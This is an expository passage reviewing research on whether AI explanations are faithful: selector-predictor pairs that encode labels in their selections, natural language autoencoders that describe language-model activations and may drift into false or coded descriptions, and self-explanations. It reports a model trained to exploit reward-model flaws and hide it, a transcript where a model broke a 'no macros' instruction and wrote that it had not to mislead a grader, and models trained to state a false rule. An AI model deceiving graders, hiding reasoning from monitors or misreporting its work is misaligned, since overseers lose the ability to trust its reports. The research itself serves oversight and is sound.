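A reader would probably distrust an explanation that consists of one pixel, but codes can be harder to notice in larger selections. On chest X-rays, L2X's predictor told enlarged hearts from normal ones with 75.0 per cent accuracy. The evaluator reached only 54.0 per cent with the same selected patches, close to chance, since about half of the images belonged to each class.

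### Codes in text

Researchers have also found likely codes in text classifiers they trained without intending to produce any. Yu, Chang and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' method on beer reviews and found that it mostly selected colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". They suspect that the selector divided the colour words into two sets, one for each label. But colour may be real evidence about a beer's appearance, so this case is only suggestive.

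Punctuation is harder to defend as evidence. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a negative review of a beer's aroma for which the same method selected only a hyphen and predicted the label correctly. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a positive review explained by a full stop, but describes the example as cherry-picked. These examples show that codes occur in practice, but not how often.

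### Features that decide which rule applies

Joint training can also hide an important feature when the predictor properly uses the values it receives. Suppose the lender assesses people in the protected group on income and years in the job, and everyone else on income and debt. Group membership determines which formula the lender uses, though neither formula includes it.

The selector can pass on income and debt for one applicant, and income and years in the job for another. The predictor can then apply a different formula depending on which fields it receives. Selecting the group field as well would add another penalty of λ without improving anything, so no explanation would include it. An auditor would see only ordinary financial fields, even though the lender treats the two groups differently.

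Jethani and colleagues call such features *control flow features*. They prove that the best joint solution omits these features if the data follow a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features, and if the penalty rises with every selected feature. The sets must differ because, if the lender used income and debt for everyone but weighted them differently by group, those two fields alone would not show which weights to apply.

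In their medical example, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. A jointly trained explainer could highlight the right scan for each patient without ever highlighting troponin.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, where the eleventh determined which of two formulas generated the label. The three jointly trained methods selected the eleventh feature in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the method and dataset. In theory, they would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete optimisation and, for L2X, to a fixed allowance of features that left room for an extra one. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature in every case.

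### When each component keeps the other in a poor solution

A selector and predictor can also get stuck on a selection that is neither a good code nor good evidence. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this *interlocking* in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose each review has two sentences, and the first is more informative. If the selector starts by picking the second sentence, the predictor learns only from second sentences and makes large errors when given a first one. Switching would therefore raise the loss, so the selector keeps picking the second sentence and the predictor keeps learning from it.

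In their numerical example, a predictor fitted to the first sentence has a loss of 1 when it receives that sentence and 20 when it receives the other. A predictor fitted to the second sentence has a loss of 2 on that one and 10 on the first. If the selector picks the first sentence with probability p, the expected losses are:

- fitted to the first sentence: p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 19p
- fitted to the second sentence: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

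For any p, the better predictor is the one with the smaller loss. Its loss is 2 at p = 0, rises to a peak of about 7.3 at p = 2/3, and falls to 1 at p = 1. Each training step is small and reduces the loss, so a pair that starts at p = 0 stays there.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. Taking the lowest of these lines at each point gives a concave curve, which bulges upwards and has its low points at the ends. Each end is a selector that always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at several of them.

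To test how strong the effect is, they trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before starting joint training. The task was to predict the rating for palate, but first sentences usually describe appearance and cover palate in just 0.2 per cent of test reviews. After 20 rounds of this initial training, the standard method selected the first sentence in every test review. It still predicted 75.6 per cent of the ratings correctly, probably because a beer's ratings for different qualities tend to rise and fall together.

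With ordinary data and no preparation, the standard method selected comments about aroma or the beer overall in more than a fifth of reviews during its first six or seven rounds of training. Ordinary training therefore shows signs of interlocking, but much weaker ones than the experiment designed to cause it.

An interlocked explanation may still be faithful to the predictor. If the predictor relies on the first sentence's description of appearance, highlighting that sentence correctly shows what the predictor used. But the explanation misleads someone who wants to know which part of the review is about palate.

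### How selection creates correlations

Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that encoding can arise even when the data has no flaws, such as punctuation that is more common in positive reviews, because the selector can create a correlation itself. Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and each contains a full stop. A full stop then carries no information about the label. But if an untrained selector happens to pick it in 300 positive reviews and 100 negative ones, three quarters of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as evidence of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking it in positive reviews and avoiding it in negative ones.

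A pattern T can be independent of the label Y in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y), while P(Y | T, g) differs from P(Y), where g is the selector that produced the sample. Cleaning the data does not prevent this, because the selector causes the imbalance.

To test the idea, Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10 per cent of each review, without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same snippets. The researchers take this as evidence that the snippets contained little real sentiment.

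The gap may have other causes. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training snippets. Snippets are also unlike the data seen by a predictor trained on full reviews, so 58 per cent may understate how much sentiment they contain.

A second experiment tests trained pairs more directly. An extra selector, the attacker, picks words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. Attacks on the standard method often succeeded, though some may have done so by picking out real opposing opinions, since a negative review can contain praise.

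### Testing the remedies

Most studies of remedies score a selection by its overlap with the words that human annotators marked as evidence. They report this overlap as F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that the annotators marked) and recall (the share of marked words that were selected). The score mainly measures plausibility. High accuracy with almost no overlap is a warning sign of encoding, but a selection that matches the annotators' words could still carry a code.

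**An adversary that reads the unselected text.** Yu, Chang and colleagues add a third component, an adversary that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training penalises the selector unless the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. This enforces comprehensiveness, meaning that little evidence for the label remains outside the selection. When the selector encodes the label by choosing the first or last word, nearly all the evidence stays outside the selection, so the adversary can predict the label easily. The blank left by the selected word also reveals its position, which encodes the label.

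Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that any selection that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact minimises the new objective, but training did not produce such a selection. On balanced data about beer appearance, a predictor could recover the label from the unselected words 74.6 per cent of the time with the standard method and 73.2 per cent with the adversary. Selections averaged only about eight words, which may have been too few to include all the evidence.

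The adversary made a larger difference when the selector also received a predicted label as input, which makes encoding easier. Without the adversary, accuracy was 85.8 per cent on the unselected words, close to the 87.1 per cent on full reviews. The selector had therefore left out nearly all the evidence, yet the predictor was right 87.0 per cent of the time from the selected words. With the adversary, accuracy on the unselected words fell to 73.6 per cent.

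So the adversary rules out codes that leave the evidence among the unselected features, at least when training succeeds. It may not make the selector include a missing control flow feature. In the lending case, group membership alone could be weak evidence about repayment once the selector has removed the financial fields, so the adversary might predict poorly even when it sees the applicant's group.

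**An opponent that imitates the selection.** Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, train a second selector on texts with the opposite label to produce selections that a discriminator cannot tell from the first selector's. If the first selector picks a full stop to signal "positive", the second can pick one in almost any negative review, and the signal stops working. Words that are much more common in positive reviews are harder to match. Chang and colleagues prove that this training leads to meaningful selections in a simplified setting that ignores word order and treats words as independent given the label.

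Liu, Wang and colleagues compared published scores for short selections. This method's F1 was about three points higher than the standard method's for appearance and palate, but for aroma it was 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the standard method.

Liu, Niu and colleagues use their attacker similarly, training the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections. The attacker's success rate then fell to about 50 per cent. F1 improved by 0.9 to 9.0 points across all nine combinations of beer rating and selection length. They ran each text experiment with only one random seed.

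In REAL-X, the predictor learns from inputs with randomly hidden features, as the EVAL-X evaluator does. The selector then learns to pick features that help this predictor, but its choices never influence the predictor's training, so the predictor cannot learn what a particular choice stands for. For example, it cannot learn to infer the lender's formula from which fields it receives, so the selector has to include group membership.

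The comparison of BASE-X with REAL-X is the best evidence that joint training causes the problem, because both methods use the same optimisation procedure and penalty. Their own predictors were about equally accurate on digits, at 93.8 and 92.8 per cent, but REAL-X scored 30 points higher under EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays and almost always ranked REAL-X first. They judged whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, so their rankings do not show that the predictor used those areas in the same way.

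On the artificial data, 2.6 to 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 per cent for INVASE. REAL-X's accuracy on digits also fell by seven points when the separate evaluator replaced its own predictor. The predictor and evaluator were both trained on random subsets of features, so the selector may have exploited peculiarities of its own predictor. With hundreds of features, a short selection is unlike the subsets either network was trained on. EVAL-X does not detect all encoded explanations, since *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports some that pass it.

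**A shared encoder.** Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the standard method worked best when the predictor learned about a fifth as fast as the selector. This suggests that a fast predictor overfits to poor early selections before the selector can improve. In their method, FR, the selector and predictor share the network that turns text into numerical representations, so the predictor benefits from what that network has learned from full texts.

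They argue that at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for any two selections made up only of uninformative words, so a hyphen could no longer stand for "negative". But one step in the proof is doubtful, because it infers that two selections must be the same if they lead to the same prediction, and a predictor can give one answer to many different selections. The result also assumes a perfectly trained model and covers only words that carry no information. In one hotel review, FR based a positive rating for cleanliness partly on words about the breakfast and the friendly staff.

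The experimental results are stronger than the proof. Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated the test in which the predictor first learns from opening sentences alone. The table shows accuracy and F1 for the palate rating. Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose A2R as the remedy for interlocking. It adds a second predictor that gives every part of the text some weight, so the selector still gets useful feedback about parts it rarely picks.

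| Rounds of preparation | Standard method | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.3% accuracy, F1 5.5 | 82.8%, F1 45.5 | 75.8%, F1 57.7 |
| 15 | 77.1%, F1 1.3 | 80.9%, F1 27.7 | 81.7%, F1 54.5 |
| 20 | 75.6%, F1 0.6 | 76.7%, F1 0.6 | 83.1%, F1 52.9 |

Only FR recovered after 20 rounds. The comparison is inexact because FR selected individual words, while the standard method and A2R selected whole sentences.

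In another test, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the selector, before joint training, to encode the label by including or omitting the first word, until this choice matched the label about 75 per cent of the time. After joint training, the standard method predicted 87.6 per cent of labels correctly, but its F1 was only 8.8. FR predicted 84.8 per cent correctly with an F1 of 51.0, compared with an F1 of 67.0 when it started without the code. Sharing the encoder makes it much easier for the selector to abandon a code, but the starting point still affects the result.

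### Encoding without an aim to deceive

Encoding in these systems is a case of shaping by training. L2X and INVASE were designed to produce informative explanations, and their objectives contain no target like the number 42 that Anders and colleagues wrote into their loss. The objectives measure only accuracy and length, and a code scores well on both. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this creates an incentive to encode, and the results on digits show that ordinary training can lead to encoding. In the experiments that start with a poorly prepared selector or predictor, researchers created the fault, so the results show that joint training can preserve a code but not how often it produces one.

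The selector and predictor can "collude", as Chang and colleagues put it, without any plan to mislead anyone. The code carries information from the selector to the predictor. Neither component has any information about a human reader, and the objective does not depend on what a reader believes, so the pair would learn the same code if nobody looked at the explanations. Both components are needed, because a code is useless until the predictor has learned to interpret it.

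The same thing can happen with other kinds of explanation. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network trained to output a linear model for each input could encode the answer in the coefficients, and two models that exchange free text might develop a private code.

Encoding also changes how the system decides. The predictor is supposed to weigh the selected evidence, but when the pair uses a code, the selector makes the decision and the predictor only translates it into a label. The explanation is misleading because it shows the predictor's input but leaves unexplained the selector's computation, which determined the answer.

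## Explainers that put a language model's internal states into words

Jethani and colleagues pointed out that two models that exchange free text could develop a private code. This is a risk for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. One model describes an internal state of a language model in English, a second model rebuilds the state from the description, and both learn from the rebuilding error. The agent is a third model, the one being described, and its parameters stay fixed.

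### From numbers to words and back

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer produces at one token. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, each list has 3,584 entries. Later layers use these numbers to predict the next token, but a person cannot read them.

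Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the agent:

- The target model is a frozen copy that supplies the activations.
- The *verbalizer* receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers. It has no layers beyond the one that produced the activation.

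Training minimises the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers scale every activation to length one and report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a system that always outputs the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If always outputting the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

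The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

The loss does not measure whether the text is readable or true. Suppose the lender's agent is now a language model processing a teacher's application. If the verbalizer writes "nurse" for every teacher and "teacher" for every nurse, the reconstructor can learn to swap them back, and the error is then as low as it would be with true descriptions.

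Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to recover an activation, not whether it describes the activation's role faithfully. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part could then be false without the test detecting it, as long as its wording doesn't increase the reconstruction error.

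Two additions keep the verbalizer's text readable. The first is a *warm start*, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, before the main training begins. Claude reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. It never receives the activations, so the summaries are guesses based on the text. The second is a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from what it learned in the warm start. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

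### Evidence that the descriptions contain real information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew roughly what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved on all five tasks during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification task. A language model that read the full text would probably do well on every task, so these tests show that the descriptions became more informative but not that they revealed anything hidden.

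In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set a harder test by asking Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, when a book was written, or an essay author's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the model cannot report when asked. However, the verbalizer that writes the descriptions is also a language model and may infer more than the activation contains.

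Editing a description can change what the agent does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the agent's activation:

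h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the agent stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the agent's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The agent almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The agent's behaviour depended on small details of the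 prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words point to a state that affects the answer, but argue that this state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce a certain output. The experiment cannot distinguish these because the edit would affect each in the same way.

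Descriptions have also led researchers to faults they could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the agent used it, as if the agent took the user for a native speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

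The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, for example. An AI auditor won if it identified the motive behind the model's habits. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the data that had created the motive. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

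The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the modified model, which had learned about the supposed flaws from invented documents. The verbalizer may therefore have recalled those documents from its own weights instead of reading the motive from the activation. An auditor would benefit either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful to the activations.

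### Signs of drift

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would probably produce a hidden code even with a warm start, but they have not seen this in their runs. To test for one, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The writing did get steadily worse. The share of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly constant.

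These checks would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one that depends on false content. If the verbalizer writes "nurse" for every teacher, a French translation will still mention a nurse, and the reconstructor can still decode that as "teacher". Finding such a code requires checking whether the explanation's claims are true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a verbalizer, which puts a model's internal states into words, and a reconstructor, which was trained with it to rebuild those states from the words. The models were small and trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A fixed template generated each text, so the true content was known exactly. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction depended on some false claims. When Dingeto substituted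 a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims continued to affect it, which suggests that the false claims had a meaning only the original pair shared.

It is unclear whether larger systems develop such codes. When Dingeto applied the same test to a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing a specific claim affected the reconstruction in only about 2 per cent of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. But the reconstruction seemed to rely mostly on the gist of the text, which meant that many false details neither improved nor worsened it.

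*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also studied a published NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found little sign of a private vocabulary. Having another model reword a description typically damaged the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as substituting a description of a different activation. Shuffling the words did about seven times as much damage as rewording, so the encoder and decoder may share some conventions about word order.

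Denamganaï then used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions, picking the one that gave the output closer to the real activation. This method picked the original description over one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one altered claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it picked the original only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 conversations, that is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Altering a claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle, by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false description in familiar words can therefore receive a higher reward than a true one in new words.

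The test assumes the verbalizer's original description was true. NLAs make many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance. The altered claims were also only about the conversation, not the model's plans or intentions.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of altering them, they found a weak preference for truth. Removing a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, although the results were noisy. Removing a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor that responds to closeness of topic would produce this pattern, since true claims are usually the closest.

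### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers repeated the method on Qwen2.5-7B to test how much an NLA depends on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They used Anthropic's code, but with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their normal system reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The line is attributed to the Roman senator Cato the Elder and is unlikely to describe Qwen's internal states. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of the main training. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens.

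The researchers then asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in the descriptions themselves. After 100 rounds, 9 per cent of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6 per cent did. The main training can therefore remove a bias introduced by the warm start, at least when the bias takes up space without helping reconstruction.

False statements were much harder to remove. In a third experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write warm-start descriptions that were related to the text but untrue. For example, Claude wrote that an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then compared the resulting NLA with the normal one on 1,000 new texts.

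The researchers called a claim *plausible* if it was true of the text, whether or not it looked convincing. For a passage about greyhounds, "the text is about dogs" is plausible. A plausible claim could still be wrong about what the model was computing, which the researchers had no way to check. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
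|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started with false descriptions ended with almost the same reconstruction score (FVE) as the normal system, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. An auditor who looked only at FVE would have missed this difference. Training also cut the normal system's share of plausible claims by almost two thirds while its FVE rose. Part of this decline may reflect worse writing rather than more false claims, since the judge gave nonsensical claims a score of zero.

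The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions can work so well. The first is that a few true details may be enough. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last token of the text correctly, and that token strongly affects the activation. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, supports this explanation, reaching an FVE of 0.67.

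The false claims may instead vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns, which would be a form of encoding. The researchers did not test this directly. Substituting an independent reconstructor, as Dingeto did, could help separate the two explanations, because a true detail should still be useful to a reconstructor that had not learned the pair's code.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's data, so the figures may not apply to larger systems. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful. According to the replication, its claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for claims that named an entity and 24 per cent for claims that gave a detail. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either small system. Anthropic found no comparable rise in false claims during training.

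### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can make descriptions less useful without garbling them. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which method the model might have used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with others that reduce the reconstruction error more.

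The researchers also used a language model to check each description against the text and likely continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. Applying this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities, while the truth-trained one described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only in a final phase of 50 rounds made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. It also made the NLA less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

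The judge ignored claims it could not check against the text, including claims about the model's internal state. The truth reward therefore does not directly encourage accuracy in these internal-state claims, which an auditor would most want to rely on.

### The agent stays the same

In the notation E(f, x), training an NLA changes the explainer E and leaves the agent f unchanged. In the replication, both NLAs described activations from the same frozen copy of Qwen, so the gap between 7.6 and 0.7 per cent plausible claims must come from the explainers. Qwen received no reward for the descriptions, and its decisions and activations would have been the same if nobody had trained an NLA. Training therefore shapes the explanations, but the agent does nothing to cause this.

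Developers change their models, and an NLA trained on one version may not work on the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to work well across fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. Dingeto found that simple linear readers of activations fell to almost chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training, even though the activations still contained the information. Realigning the old and new activations restored the readers' accuracy. Training the agent on NLA output would raise a different problem, because the agent could then adapt to the explainer.

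A frozen agent may also have learned earlier to take an evaluator into account. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions portrayed that line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. If the descriptions are right, the model was trying to influence how a grader judged its code, but they do not suggest that it had taken an explainer of its activations into account.

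## Explanations that the agent writes itself

Training a natural language autoencoder leaves the agent unchanged. But a language model that explains its own answers is both the explainer E and the agent f, so a training step that changes one can change the other.

Suppose the lender retrains its language model to stop penalising members of the protected group. The model's written reasons might change to match, or they might still describe the old rule. Training the model on better reasons might change what it writes but not how it decides. Experiments published in 2026 include cases where explanation and behaviour change together and cases where one changes without the other.

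### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained language models to answer questions about their own behaviour. Each question identified a cue in a prompt, and the model had to say whether and how its answer would change without that cue. In one task, the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "Hint: A". In another, the model judged people's conduct in stories from an internet forum, and the cue determined whether the story was framed in the first or third person. In a third, the cue gave the user a role, such as fiction writer, and the model predicted whether it would comply with a request.

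To find the correct explanations, the researchers ran the original model with and without each cue. They did this once, before training, and never updated the results. The training loss had two parts:

L = −log p(correct explanation) + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The first part rewards the model for reproducing the explanations. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows as the model's ordinary answers move away from the original model's. The penalty limited changes in behaviour, but by the end of training the main model, Qwen3-8B, still reacted to some cues differently from the original.

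These changes make it possible to distinguish imitation from self-description. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so its correct explanation is that the answer would change. If the trained model answers B either way, a memorised explanation would still describe a change, while a faithful one would describe none. In test cases where the two explanations differed, the model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals, although no training example had described the new behaviour.

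Without the penalty, the model's behaviour moved further from the original, and the explanations described the original model better than the current one. Shared parameters are therefore not enough to keep an explanation up to date.

Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations must match the model's current behaviour most of the time. To test this, they generated new explanations at every training step and made a chosen share of them correct for the current model. The model learned to describe itself when at least 70 per cent were correct. At 60 per cent or less, it explained neither its current nor its original behaviour well.

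Another experiment suggests that 70 per cent is not a general minimum. The researchers replaced Qwen's explanations with Llama-3.1-8B's, only 53 per cent of which were correct for the original Qwen. The trained model still described its own behaviour better than that of either original model, although its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. A test of different learning rates also gave evidence against the agreement hypothesis, so other factors probably matter too.

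The model could also explain behaviour that it had learned from other training data. The researchers added nonsense questions with invented answers to the training data, but no explanations of how hints affected those answers. The model explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5 per cent of these questions and on 79.8 per cent of new nonsense questions. A version that had not trained on the nonsense questions could predict this behaviour only at chance level. Explanations also reflected the changes in behaviour when the added data were real conversations, or the kind of empathetic dialogue that makes models more likely to agree with users.

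Matching outputs don't prove that the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer. For the hint task, the researchers copied internal activations from one run of the model into another and measured how the answer and explanation changed. Copies that shifted the answer usually shifted the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the penalised model explained its answers using part of the computation that produced them.

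The setting is narrow because the researchers trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, and the question always identified that cue. When an applicant asks why the lender refused a loan, the model has to find the relevant factor itself.

### How much self-explanations help an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examines freer explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, without training them further. Each model read a short description of a case, such as a patient with possible heart disease, then gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, tried to guess the first model's answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The similar cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

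The study measures the benefit as *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent, meaning that they removed a net 30 per cent of its errors. A negative value means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

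The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The benefit varied greatly by subject. Averaged over models, NSG was 42.8 per cent for diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

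A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question cannot score 100 per cent. The researchers estimated that Qwen3-32B could score at most 77.8 per cent and Gemma 3 27B at most 91.0 per cent. The models scored 35.6 and 34.9 per cent respectively, so random variation accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100 per cent.

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. In the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's. The difference is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But explanations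 from a model that had only the question and the answer provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit, so a high NSG is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Some explanations made the predictions worse. The study calls an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It went straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men, although following its stated principle would have meant going straight again.

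Despite such examples, the broader pattern does not suggest that models hide their social biases. In predictions of people's income, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the factors most relevant to the task. They stress that these models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to models that do. An average gain also does not guarantee that any single explanation is reliable.

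### Stating one rule while following another

A developer can train a model to decide by one rule and state another. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* to test whether interpretability tools still work when a model's own account is false. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from descriptions with ten fields. Each copy learned a randomly chosen rule that used one to four of those fields.

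A third of the models also learned to state the true rule after each answer. Another third learned to state a false rule that used none of the same fields. In the lending case, such a model might refuse applicants because of debt and group membership but give age and years in the job as its reasons. The rest learned only to answer. The researchers kept only models whose decisions were more than 95 per cent accurate, so learning to state a false rule did not stop a model from following the true one.

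The researchers then measured how the stated reasons affected an outside observer. GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions and tried to infer the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then applied the inferred rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the model's decisions.

| What the model had learned to state | Prediction without its reasons | Prediction with its reasons |
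|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| No rule | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% |

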